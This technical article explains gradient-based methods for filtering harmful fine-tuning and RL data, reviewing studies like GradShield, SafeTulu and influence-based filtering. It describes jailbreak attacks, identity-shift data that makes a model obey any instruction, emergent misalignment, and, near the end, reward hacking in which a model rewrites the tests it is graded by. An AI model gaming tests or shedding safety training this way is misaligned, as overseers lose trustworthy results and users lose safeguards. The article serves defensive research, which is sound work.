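Take an example with a single token, where a = (1, 2) and δ = (3, 1). Its gradient has the rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). A second example has a′ = (2, 1) and δ′ = (1, −1), which gives the rows (2, 1) and (−2, −1). Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up gives 6 + 6 − 2 − 2 = 8. But a · a′ is 4 and δ · δ′ is 2, and their product is also 8, without any need to build the matrices. For longer examples, the same identity applies to every pair of tokens:

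⟨G, G′⟩ = Σₜ Σₛ (δₜ · δ′ₛ)(aₜ · a′ₛ).

This is the ghost product, and summing it over the linear layers gives the exact inner product for their parameters. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a gradient has 16.8 million entries, while a and δ together have 8,192 per token. The saving shrinks as examples get longer, because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the length. According to *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024), the method saves memory when 2T² < d₁d₂, where T is the number of tokens and d₁ and d₂ are the layer's dimensions. For this layer, the limit is about 2,900 tokens.

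Wang and colleagues put the reference example through the same backward pass as the training batch, which produces all the vectors they need. With enough GPU memory, training this way is as fast as ordinary training. In a test on GPT-2, the inner product predicted how much a single update would change the reference loss, generally with an error below 10 percent. They computed scores throughout a training run but waited until it ended to remove the examples with negative total scores, then trained again. About 16 percent of the Pile, an already curated pretraining dataset, had negative scores.

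The ghost product can also give the cosine, since an example's product with itself is the squared length of its gradient. *PRISM* (2026), an online method for choosing examples within each batch, computes the products of all pairs in the batch, corrected for the optimiser's scaling. It uses these products to separate a direction that the examples share from outliers with unusually large gradients.

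### LoRA and random projection

LoRA makes the gradients themselves smaller, because at rank 8 a layer of the same size has 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. LoRA saves less time than memory, because backpropagation still has to pass error vectors through the frozen layers. By the estimate that Jiao and colleagues use, LoRA halves the compute for the backward pass, so the backward pass takes about as much compute as the forward pass.

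A LoRA gradient also contains only part of the information in the full gradient. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to the frozen weights. B usually starts at zero and A at random values. Before training, the gradient for A is therefore zero, and the gradient for B is the full gradient multiplied by Aᵀ, which is a random projection of the full gradient.

Such compression can preserve inner products. For example, we can replace each vector with a single number by adding up its entries with random signs, using the same signs for both vectors. For the gradient (3, 4) and reference (1, 0) from the start of this section, the signs (+, +) give 7 and 1, whose product is 7. The signs (+, −) give −1 and 1, whose product is −1. The other two sign patterns give the same two products, so the average is 3, which is the true inner product. This works because matching entries always have the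 same sign, so their products are unchanged, while the products of non-matching entries are added as often as they are subtracted and cancel on average.

One random number per vector gives a very noisy estimate, so a filter uses k of them. With independent random weights, the error in the cosine is around 1/√k when the true cosine is small, regardless of how many parameters the model has. DABUF and LESS use k = 8,192, which gives an error of about 0.01. That makes little difference to a cosine of 0.3 but could hide one of 0.005.

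A full random matrix that compresses a billion parameters to 8,192 numbers would have 8 trillion entries. Because the gradient is built from outer products of a and δ, a filter can instead project a and δ separately with two small matrices before multiplying them. *OPUS* (2026), which selects pretraining data at every step, uses CountSketch, which gives each coordinate a random sign and adds it to one of a fixed number of buckets.

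### Scoring a million examples

The ghost product works well within a batch, where both sets of vectors are in memory. To compare a million examples with tens of thousands of references, it is more practical to compute a compact version of each gradient once and store it. SimpleLoRIF, which Reddy and colleagues used to filter Tulu 3, does this in several steps.

It first projects the input and error vectors of each layer to 32 numbers each, which reduces the layer's gradient to a 32 × 32 matrix, or 1,024 numbers. It then approximates this matrix by a single outer product uvᵀ and stores only u and v, which takes 64 numbers. By the ghost identity, the similarity of two examples in that layer is (u · u′)(v · v′), and the score is the sum of these similarities over the layers. The approximation works if one pattern dominates an example's gradient in each layer. It loses weaker patterns, and a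 few harmful tokens in a long response might produce such a pattern.

Using only the last four of the model's transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up most of the network, saves the most time, because the backward pass starts at the model's output and can stop after those four. Storing full gradients of a 0.6-billion-parameter model for every example in Tulu 3 would take more than 2 million gigabytes. The compressed gradients take about 7 gigabytes if each block has seven linear layers, as is common.

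Reddy and colleagues chose the last four blocks based on a mathematics test, which measured how well similarity to the training data predicted which problems a model would newly solve after training. Four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684 and a 92 percent speedup. Two blocks gave an AUC of 0.65, and six or eight added little. The test scored examples by cosine, although the method's stated similarity formula is an inner product. The test also did not involve safety, so the last four blocks might be a poor choice for detecting harm. But filtering still produced safer models, which suggests that enough of the signal remains.

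The table lists reported scoring times.

| Source | Data scored | Scoring model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | 939,343 examples | Qwen 3 0.6B, last four blocks | 61 minutes on 8 H100s |
| Jiao and colleagues, safety | About 10,000 examples | Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 8 hours on one A6000 |
| Jiao and colleagues, fine-tuning | 200,000 examples | Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 9 hours on one L40S |
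| Jiao and colleagues, pretraining | 1 million texts of 2,048 tokens | 1B model | 10 hours on 8 L40S |
| Coalson and colleagues, with curvature | 1 billion tokens | Llama 3.2 1B | 145 hours on one H100 |
| Coalson and colleagues, with curvature | 1 billion tokens | Pythia 160M, with faster code | 7.5 hours on one H100 |

These times depend heavily on the hardware, the software and the length of the examples. The two rows for Llama 3.1 8B differ almost twentyfold in time per example. Reddy and colleagues got their low figure partly by scoring with a smaller model than the 1- to 8-billion-parameter models they later trained.

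Hu and colleagues score examples with the model they will fine-tune. GradShield needs one gradient pass per example, so scoring takes about as much compute as one extra epoch, or pass through the dataset. The reference gradient needs only one safety prompt, which adds almost nothing. If a three-epoch job fails its safety test, the original run, the scoring and a second run on the filtered data take about seven epochs of compute instead of three, and each further attempt at setting the threshold adds up to three more.

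You can also estimate the inner product without per-example gradients. The inner product is symmetric, so training on an example changes the reference loss by about as much as training on the reference changes the example's loss. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) uses this to select fine-tuning data, measuring the loss on every candidate before and after training briefly on the reference set. A safety filter could train a copy of the model on harmful responses and remove the examples whose loss fell most. This takes two forward passes per example and no backward pass on the candidates, but it gives only the inner product, since the cosine also requires each gradient's length.

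### Scoring every batch of a large run

Jiao and colleagues use the standard estimate that full training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. An online filter that scores candidates separately and then trains on the ones it keeps does much of this computation twice. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) tested such a filter, which draws twice as many candidates as it needs, ranks them by cosine similarity with a small validation batch, and trains on the top half. If scoring takes a full forward and backward pass, each step takes about three times the usual compute.

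Ghost products can avoid most of this. The training software can keep the input and error vectors from one backward pass, compute the scores, and then add up only the gradients of the examples that pass the filter. The main extra computation comes from the references. Adding 16 of them to a batch of 128 examples of similar length increases computation by about 12 percent, not counting the products. Keeping the vectors for all layers until the scores are ready also takes a lot of memory, which is a serious constraint for large models.

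A developer could also score examples less often. In the 2024 experiment, selecting only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 kept 96 percent of the benefit of continuous selection with less than a fifth of the extra computation. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) saves computation by comparing an up-to-date reference with stored candidate gradients and recomputing only some of those gradients, since recomputing all of them takes much more computation than recomputing the reference.

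These methods select data to improve learning, so a gap in scoring only makes training somewhat less efficient. A safety filter that stopped between steps 2,000 and 20,000 would admit every harmful example in between. Scoring those examples less precisely, for instance with a smaller model or only the last few blocks, would be safer than leaving them unscored.

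## Finding harmful examples in fine-tuning data

Chat models can become less safe after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data that contains nothing harmful. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) uses gradients to look for the examples responsible. It fine-tunes a model on only the 100 examples its score ranks as most dangerous, then counts how many harmful requests the model answers. The paper's aim is to diagnose the problem, but a filter would use the same ranking to decide which examples to remove.

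### Harmful answers minus safe answers

The reference comes from ten requests for help with illegal activities. He and colleagues paired each request with an answer that complied and with safe answers that refused or explained why not. If g_harm is the average gradient of the harmful answers and g_safe that of the safe ones, the score of a candidate example z is

score(z) = g_z · g_harm − g_z · g_safe.

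This equals g_z · (g_harm − g_safe), so the two averages can be combined into a single reference direction. Suppose a model has two parameters, one that mostly reflects the subject of crime and one that reflects whether the model complies. If g_harm is (5, 1) and g_safe is (5, −1), their difference is (0, 2). A harmless example about criminal law with the gradient (3, 0) then scores 15 against g_harm alone, but 0 against the difference.

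The researchers scaled each example's gradient to length 1, because unscaled gradients biased the scores toward short answers. They used only the first ten tokens of each answer, where a model usually shows whether it will refuse. They computed the scores on Llama 2 7B Chat before any fine-tuning. The candidates came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public instruction datasets, after a keyword search had removed harmful and safety-related examples.

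The table gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning, in percent, averaged over five runs. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-3.5 gave the answer the highest harmfulness rating.

| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 highest scores, harmful answers only | 46.6 | 4.9 |
| 100 lowest scores, harmful answers only | 53.1 | 47.9 |
| 100 highest scores, harmful minus safe | 66.5 | 53.3 |
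| 100 lowest scores, harmful minus safe | 3.8 | 17.5 |
| Whole dataset | 34.6 | 44.8 |

The original model's rate was 0 percent, and training on 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 65.8 percent, so the 100 harmless-looking examples from Alpaca did as much damage.

Without the safe answers, the lowest-scoring examples did more damage than the highest-scoring ones, so a filter based on the ranking would have kept some of the worst data. Subtracting the safe answers reversed this order on both datasets, although Dolly's lowest-scoring examples still did about twice as much damage as random ones. Matching the model's internal activations instead of gradients worked slightly better on Alpaca (71.0 percent) and worse on Dolly (31.8 percent).

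Many of the selected examples were lists. In Alpaca, 45 of the top 100 asked for one, such as five activities to keep kids occupied. When He et al. built the reference from hate speech instead of illegal activities, 32 of the top 100 were maths or unit-conversion questions. To test the effect of lists without the gradient score, they took random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the front. The attack success rate rose from 13.0 to 55.5 percent. The requests had not changed, so the format of the answers must have caused most of the increase. They suggest that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of a response, and that learning to begin with "1." makes the model less likely to begin with "I'm sorry".

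The experiment closest to filtering used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Fine-tuning on 100 random problems gave an attack success rate of 41.0 percent, and fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-scoring ones gave 19.4 percent. Accuracy on new problems was 18.4 percent before fine-tuning, 21.0 percent after fine-tuning on the random set, and 19.2 percent after fine-tuning on the low-scoring set. The safer set may have taught less maths, but the runs varied too much to be sure.

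These experiments show that a small set of benign examples can break a model's safety when it is the only fine-tuning data, but not that Alpaca would be safe without those 100 examples, since many other lists would remain. The damage was much smaller with batches of 50 than with batches of 10 or 20, which suggests that such examples do less damage when diluted among ordinary ones.

### One probe prompt and two words

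GradShield needs no collection of harmful answers. Its reference is the safety rating described earlier, which Hu and colleagues compute on the original model with a single harmful request as a probe:

S = logit("I") − logit("Sure").

A logit is the model's raw score for a token. The harmfulness score of a training example z is then

score(z) = u_z · ∇S,

where u_z is the example's gradient after any rescaling by the optimiser, and ∇S is the direction that raises S fastest. Training on an example with a high score makes "Sure" more likely relative to "I".

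The two words track the change in the model's safety well. Before harmful fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B always began its response to harmful requests with "I". Within 10 to 15 update steps it had switched to "Sure", and the attack success rate began to rise as S began to fall. The choice of probe made little difference, since scores from one probe had a correlation of 0.92 with the average scores from nine others.

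In the main experiments, Hu and colleagues mixed 1,000 ordinary examples, in which the model summarises chat conversations, with 100 harmful ones. They used three kinds of harmful data. The first pairs harmful requests with answers that comply. The second is red-teaming conversations, in which people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. The third, identity-shift data, contains nothing openly harmful but gives the model a new persona that obeys every instruction. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each mixture with LoRA. GradShield scored the examples offline, using the original model, and set the removal threshold automatically from the distribution of scores.

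The table shows the attack success rate in percent on 100 harmful requests. The identity-shift results are averages over five runs.

| Defence | Harmful answers | Red-teaming data | Identity shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| None | 98 | 16 | 75 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 75 | 21 | 29 |
| Llama Guard, a text classifier | 7 | 11 | 53 |
| SafeInstr, which adds 100 safety examples | 93 | 0 | 8 |
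| BackdoorAlign, which adds 11 safety examples with a special prefix | 84 | 2 | 11 |
| GradShield | 1 | 6 | 1 |

GradShield lowered the rate from 98 to 1 percent with the harmful answers and from 75 to 1 percent with the identity-shift data, without making the summaries worse. When news classification, maths or science questions replaced the summaries, the rate was 96 to 99 percent without a defence and at most 5 percent with GradShield. Accuracy on the two sets of science questions fell by 2 and 3 points.

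On the red-teaming data, both methods that add safety examples did better than GradShield, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that GradShield outperforms all baselines. The gap is small, with 6 non-refusals in 100 for GradShield and 0 or 2 for the other methods, compared with 4 before fine-tuning. But those two methods failed badly on the harmful answers, so a developer who doesn't know what is in the data would still have reason to prefer GradShield.

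Hu and colleagues did not compare their filter with random removal, but this matters less than usual because removing 100 of the 1,100 examples at random would leave about 91 of the harmful ones, far too many to explain a rate of 1 percent. A bigger weakness is that the harmful examples differ from chat summaries in subject and format, so a filter could do well by removing whatever isn't a summary. The score seems to measure more than that, because the varied instructions in Alpaca also scored lower than the harmful datasets. Still, a mixture that included safe answers to harmful requests would be a harder test, since such answers reduced the accuracy of every gradient score in the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues.

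The filter and the safety test also measure nearly the same thing. The test counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", and the reference direction raises the chance of starting with "I". A model that learned to open with a refusal and then comply could pass the test. GPT-4.1's ratings make this unlikely. The average rating, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), fell from 4.96 to 1.04 for the harmful answers and from 3.75 to 1.01 for the identity-shift data.

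GradShield also assumes that the provider has a completely reliable safety test, because it filters only after a fine-tuned model has failed one. Hu and colleagues explicitly exclude backdoors (harmful behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger) and training data written in cipher, since both can get past the test. Emergent misalignment could be a problem for the same reason. A model trained on insecure code might refuse openly harmful requests but still give malicious advice in response to innocent ones. If the test contained only harmful requests, such a model could pass and the filter would never run. The method also needs the original model to be safe, because the scores become unreliable if that model has already learned from harmful data.

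### From insecure code to harmful advice

Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients connect insecure code with the emergent misalignment it causes. They took two models that other researchers had already fine-tuned on such code, a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 24 billion, and used each model's own misaligned answers as the reference. For each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples, the score was the average similarity to those answers:

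score(z) = (1/m) Σⱼ g_z · hⱼ,

where h₁ to h_m are the gradients of the m misaligned answers.

The resulting AUCs were 0.865 for Mistral and 0.604 for Qwen, which is a large difference for filtering. If the scores for secure and insecure code were both bell-shaped with the same spread, a threshold that caught 80 percent of the insecure code would also remove about 24 percent of the secure code on Mistral and about 68 percent on Qwen.

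This method can help explain damage that has already happened, but it wouldn't have prevented it. The scores come from a single checkpoint after the harmful fine-tuning, and the reference consists of answers that only the misaligned model gives. The scores separated the two kinds of code hardly better than chance when computed on the models before that fine-tuning.

Some of the separation could come from the models' earlier training, whatever the reference. Both had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, and training on an example changes its gradient. Reddy and colleagues also swapped the references. Mistral's AUC was still 0.832 when it scored the code against Qwen's misaligned answers, but Qwen's AUC fell to 0.247 when it used Mistral's answers, meaning that the secure example usually got the higher score. Both sets of answers are misaligned, so something other than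 harmfulness, perhaps style, must have a large effect on Qwen's scores. Using each model's harmless answers as a reference would help show how much of the signal comes from misalignment.

### Filtering Tulu 3

For their Tulu 3 filter, which runs before training, Reddy and colleagues used 43,469 unsafe answers from the public dataset SafeRLHF as the reference. Averaging so many gradients could hide a lot. If half of them pointed in one direction and half in the opposite direction, the average would be zero, and no training example would match it. They therefore grouped the unsafe answers into clusters with similar gradients and compared each training example with the cluster it matched best:

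score(z) = max over clusters c of (1/|c|) Σ g_z · hₜ,

where the sum runs over the unsafe answers t in cluster c, and |c| is the number of answers in it. They removed the top 20 percent, about 188,000 examples, and called the remaining dataset SafeTulu.

After scoring the data with Qwen 3 0.6B, the researchers trained four larger models on SafeTulu and on several alternative datasets, with three runs each. One alternative left out a random 20 percent of the data. Another left out the 20 percent that a language model rated least safe based on the text. A third used the harmful-minus-safe score of He and colleagues, computed from safe and unsafe SafeRLHF answers to the same prompts.

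The main safety test used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. The table shows the attack success rate in percent.

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random removal | Text judge | Harmful minus safe | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
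| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu gave the lowest attack success rate for all four models. Reddy and colleagues describe this as a reduction of "up to 22%", which is relative to the starting rate. The rate fell by 10.7 percentage points (22 percent) for Qwen, 7.7 points (20 percent) for the small Llama model, and 7.0 points (14 percent) for the small Olmo model. At least 30 percent of the attacks still succeeded against each of these three models.

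The 8B model's relative reduction was larger, at 40 percent, but is the hardest to interpret. Removing examples at random accounted for 2.0 points of the 4.7-point reduction. SafeTulu's lead over the text judge was only 1.7 points, with standard errors of 0.6 and 0.7, so three runs are too few to rule out chance. The evidence for the three smaller models is much stronger.

A second attack, ActorBreaker, starts with innocent questions and leads the model toward the harmful request over several turns. SafeTulu had the lowest attack success rate here too, but the improvements over the full dataset were smaller, between 3.0 and 6.7 points. The largest was again for Qwen, whose three unfiltered runs varied widely (standard error 4.4 points).

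Filtering out a fifth of the data reduced ability only slightly. The next table shows average scores across six tests of general knowledge, instruction following, maths, coding and medicine.

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random removal | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 33.0 | 36.5 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.2 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 22.1 | 21.5 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9 | 51.2 | 51.3 |

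The apparent gain for Qwen probably has little to do with safety filtering, because removing examples at random produced most of it. The unfiltered Qwen runs were erratic, with a standard error of 8.2 points on one maths test, so one of them may have gone badly. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, filtering slightly lowered the share refused for three models and raised it by 1.6 points for Olmo, so the filtered models didn't become safer by refusing everything.

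The harmful-minus-safe score did surprisingly poorly on Tulu 3, given that subtracting the safe answers had been essential on Alpaca and Dolly. But the experiments differed in several ways. He and colleagues used ten requests from one category of harm and suspected that mixing categories would add noise. The Tulu 3 version averages over all the harms in SafeRLHF, while SafeTulu keeps them in separate clusters. A score that used clusters and also subtracted the safe answers might beat both.

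### Does the score find causes?

A filter can recognise examples that look harmful without finding the ones that change the model. The test is to remove the examples it flags, retrain, and compare the result with random removal. SafeTulu passes this test on the smaller models, because randomly removing the same amount of data did not make any of them clearly safer.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ran a stricter test in which every training example was bad, so a filter couldn't succeed just by telling good advice from bad. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, and about 45 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned.

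They built the reference from the misaligned model's own answers, ten for each of 44 questions. A judge rated each answer from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned), and the reference was

g_ref = Σᵢ (s̄ − sᵢ) · gᵢ,

where sᵢ is an answer's rating, s̄ the average rating for the same question, and gᵢ the gradient of the loss on that answer. Misaligned answers count positively and aligned ones negatively, so what they have in common tends to cancel. The researchers scored the training data offline, at the end of fine-tuning, using either the cosine or a method with a curvature correction. They then removed 20 percent of the data and trained again from the original model, with 12 runs for each condition.

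| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the highest influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence | almost 55% |

These figures are for the method with the curvature correction, but cosine similarity did almost as well on this and two other sets of bad advice. Filtering with WildGuard, the text classifier from the earlier benchmark, changed the rate much less. Removing the examples it rated most harmful had no significant effect, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47 percent.

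Paulo and colleagues also split the data into ten equal groups by score and trained a model on each. Misalignment generally rose with the score, including across the middle groups. The model trained on the top group had a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than a model trained on a random group of the same size, and the model trained on the bottom group had a rate about 20 points lower. This is good evidence that the scores reflect real differences in how the examples affect a model.

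Better recognition of bad examples did not lead to better filtering. In a mixture of half good and half bad advice, WildGuard had an AUC of 0.9998 and the curvature-corrected score had an AUC of 0.9171. Yet removing the 20 percent of examples with the highest curvature-corrected scores left a slightly less misaligned model than removing the same share using WildGuard. This is possible because removing 20 percent of the data can't eliminate all the bad advice when half the data is bad, so the result depends on which bad examples are removed. If 50 percent had been removed, WildGuard could have filtered out nearly all the bad advice, and its more accurate labels would probably have made it the better filter.

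*Concept Influence* reports similar retraining tests on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. It replaces the harmful answer in the reference with a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". The reference gradient is then the direction of parameter change that moves the activations along that trait direction. In offline tests on Qwen 2.5 7B, removing the highest-scoring examples before retraining lowered the trait on every dataset, and this reference worked better than one built from the model's answers. Training on the full insecure-code mixture gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, but training on a small, high-scoring part of it gave a score about ten times as high. This suggests that harmful examples can have a strong effect that is masked when the model trains on the whole dataset.

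Retraining shows that a group of examples has an effect, but not that each example in the group contributes to it. If a tenth of the examples missing from SafeTulu caused all the harm, the attack success rates would be the same, and the filter would have removed nearly 170,000 examples unnecessarily. We also can't rely on the score to judge individual examples, because Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates poorly predicted the effect of removing one example and retraining a neural network.

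The effect of an example also depends on the model. Paulo and colleagues compared cosine scores from different models on the same data. On automotive advice, most pairs of models had a rank correlation between 0.3 and 0.6, and on career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Two runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from another model still helped to filter OLMo's data, but generally less than OLMo's own scores. SafeTulu's scores worked on models from three families. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a general loss of safety leaves a more widely shared signal than emergent misalignment does.

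Some of the measured influence may reflect how well an example teaches the narrow task. Models trained on only the least influential 20 percent of the bad advice gave bad advice less often even within the same subject, slightly under 80 percent of the time compared with about 95 percent for the full dataset. Some of the most influential examples make absurd claims, such as that Seattle bans networking meetups. Many of the least influential are merely unhelpful, such as one that recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. A judge's ratings of wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but filtering by those ratings changed the model less than filtering by gradients.

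The approach doesn't work for every behaviour. The post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes removing the top 10 or 25 percent of 25,000 fine-tuning documents for various broad behaviours, which often had no more effect than removing documents at random.

To find out why an example is harmful, researchers have to change one feature at a time, as He and colleagues did when they rewrote random answers as lists. SafeTulu's filter removed maths examples with Python errors unusually often, but the errors may or may not be why those examples were harmful. Reddy and colleagues propose a similar experiment that would remove only those examples, train again, and check whether the attack success rate falls.

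## Filtering reinforcement learning rollouts with the reward as reference

A filter can score an entire fine-tuning dataset before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data and every update changes what it generates next, so the filter has to run repeatedly during training and needs a reference that stays available throughout. The reward is an obvious candidate because training already computes it. Using the reward as the reference works well when the errors in the data are scattered, but it can fail badly when the model is exploiting the reward.

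### The sign of the advantage

The update multiplies each rollout's gradient by its advantage, A. If g_y is the ordinary gradient of the loss on rollout y, and g_hack is the gradient of the loss on some known hacks, the similarity score is

score(y) = A · (g_y · g_hack).

Suppose the inner product is 2 for a rollout that rewrites the tests. If this is the only one of four attempts to pass, its advantage is +1.73 and its score is 3.46, so training on it makes hacking more likely. If a reviewer instead catches the hack and sets its reward to 0, while one honest attempt passes, its advantage is −0.58 and its score is −1.16. The filter should keep the rollout in this second case, because training on it makes hacking less likely. A filter that ignored the advantage would give the rollout a score of 2 in both cases and remove it both times.

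Cosine similarity depends on the sign of the advantage but not its size. A rollout with an advantage of 0.1 gets the same cosine as an otherwise identical one with an advantage of 1.73, although its effect on the update is 17 times smaller.

Rollouts with negative advantages matter for ordinary learning too. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) generated many rollouts per prompt and trained on only some of them. Training on just the highest-reward ones could make the model significantly worse, because it no longer learned what to avoid.

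### What happens to the rest of the group

In GRPO, removing one rollout can change the advantages of the others. Suppose four attempts at a task get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the first is a hack. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. After dropping the hack, the developers can either keep both values or recompute them from the three remaining rewards.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage in full group | Hack dropped, old mean and deviation | Hack dropped, new mean and deviation |
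|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 1 | +1 | | |
| Honest success | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1.41 |
| Failure | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.71 |
| Failure | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.71 |

Recomputing the advantages without the hack makes the honest success count for 41 percent more and each failure for 29 percent less. If the old advantages are kept, the hack still affects training after its removal, because it raised the average reward against which GRPO compares the failures. The effect is worst when the hack was the only success. The three honest failures then keep advantages of −0.58 each, with no success to reinforce, and making them less likely raises the probability of everything else the model might write, including the hack. Recomputing sets all three advantages to zero.

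Xu and colleagues recompute the mean and standard deviation of the rewards from only the rollouts they keep. Their preferred rule keeps the set of rollouts with the most varied rewards, which for pass/fail rewards can mean equal numbers of successes and failures. Training with this rule reached ordinary GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster, so dropping rollouts doesn't have to slow learning if the right ones are kept.

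Some versions of GRPO, such as the Dr. GRPO described in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. With Dr. GRPO, dropping the hack would move the honest success in the table from +0.5 to +0.67, and each failure from −0.5 to −0.33. The order of operations also matters when developers penalise a hack instead of dropping it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) lowers the rewards of suspected hacks before computing the group's mean and standard deviation, so that normalisation doesn't undo the penalty.

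Recomputing has a risk of its own when the reward includes small bonuses or penalties. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) examines a reward of 1 or 0 for the outcome, minus a length penalty. In a group where every answer is wrong, the shortest wrong answer gets a positive advantage, and training reinforces it. The experiment imitates a real incident in which a search agent's answers shrank from about 24 characters to about 7.

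A hack filter could leave a group with only failures. If both successes in a group of four are hacks and the filter drops them, two failures remain, perhaps with rewards of −0.02 and −0.04. Normalisation turns these into advantages of +1 and −1. One remedy is to set all advantages to zero in any group that no longer contains both a success and a failure.

### Iterative influence-based filtering

*A Snapshot of Influence* introduced the best-known filter of this kind, iterative influence-based filtering (IIF). It works with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO that gets the expected score from a second network trained to predict future reward. In the control tasks, where a program steers a simulated vehicle or robot, IIF filters single records. Each record holds a situation s, the action a that the program took, and an estimate Â of the action's advantage. One round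 has five steps:

1. The current policy, meaning the model being trained, acts in its environment and fills a buffer, usually with 2,048 records.
2. IIF defines a return target, the average of Â · log π(a | s) over the buffer, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action. The target rises when better-than-expected actions become more likely.
3. IIF scores each record by the inner product of its own gradient and the gradient of the target. Both come from the parameters at the start of the round.
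4. IIF removes a set share of the records with negative scores.
5. PPO trains on the remaining records, and the improved policy fills a new buffer.

IIF scores the data only once per round, before PPO makes several passes over the same buffer (ten in most of the control tasks). It needs no extra rollouts because the buffer supplies both the training data and the reference.

The score has a simple meaning. Let uᵢ be the direction in which record i alone would move the policy. At the start of a round, PPO's limits on the size of an update have no effect yet, and uᵢ is just Âᵢ times the gradient of log π(aᵢ | sᵢ). The gradient of the return target is the average of these directions, so leaving out the minor terms that PPO usually adds,

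score(i) = uᵢ · (1/n) Σⱼ uⱼ.

A record gets a high score if its update aligns with the buffer's average update, and a negative score if its update opposes that average. IIF thus removes the records whose updates most oppose the average.

### Results on control tasks and a language model

On six control tasks, IIF matched the best performance of standard training in 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds and 29 to 72 percent less time. It also finished with a higher return on almost every task. Dropping a similar number of records at random gave significantly worse results than standard training, so the gains came from the choice of which records to drop.

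The time savings may not carry over to other set-ups. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, used IIF as a baseline for their own filter, which follows a record's effects over several rounds. IIF again needed less data, using 53 to 86 percent as much as standard training across their six tasks. But it took about 10 percent longer on one task and 33 percent longer on FrozenLake, where *A Snapshot of Influence* had reported a saving of 31 percent. The two groups used different versions of PPO and measured time differently. Liu and colleagues also tested how well one-round scores of this type predict the effect of removing groups of records and training for two more rounds. The rank correlations were only 0.06 and 0.14 on two simulated robots.

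In FrozenLake, a program has to cross a small grid without falling into a hole. The task is simple enough that the true advantage of each action can be estimated by averaging over many attempts. The lowest-scoring records often had advantage estimates with the wrong sign and a large error. Some rewarded the program for moving away from the goal, and others punished it for moving closer. IIF can find such records because most estimates for similar situations are right, so a record with the wrong sign changes the program in the opposite direction from most of the others.

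*A Snapshot of Influence* also tested filtering records directly by the error in their advantage. This worked about as well as IIF in FrozenLake. In MiniGrid, which has many more possible situations, it did worse than no filtering, probably because the estimates of the true advantage were too noisy.

The language model experiment used GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters. The model continued prompts from a toxicity dataset, and a classifier rewarded it for non-toxic continuations. IIF filtered whole rollouts from a buffer of 256 and dropped about half in each round. Computing the scores took 2 seconds, but the smaller training set cut the total time per round from 88 to 45 seconds. Training also converged in about half as many rounds, which reduced the total runtime to about a quarter.

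The filtered model was also less toxic on a different test set scored by a different classifier, so it had not merely learned to exploit the classifier used in training. The choice of reference target mattered, even though every version used the same reward. A target that used only the advantage at the last token, where the classifier's reward is given, worked well. The standard return target, which uses the advantages of all tokens, helped at first but ended at the same level as ordinary PPO.

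### Why a successful hack looks helpful

None of these experiments tested reward hacking, but the formula suggests that IIF would not filter out successful hacks. The wrong advantages in FrozenLake are errors in estimating the reward, whereas a successful hack does earn the reward, so its positive advantage is accurate even though the reward is flawed.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, use a coding environment where a model can redefine the function that runs the tests. Passing earns the same reward whether the model solved the problem or replaced the tests. When hacking began to increase rapidly, honest attempts succeeded only about 35 percent of the time, while the hack passes reliably. On average, a hack therefore has a higher advantage than an honest attempt, and it enters the return target with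 a positive weight.

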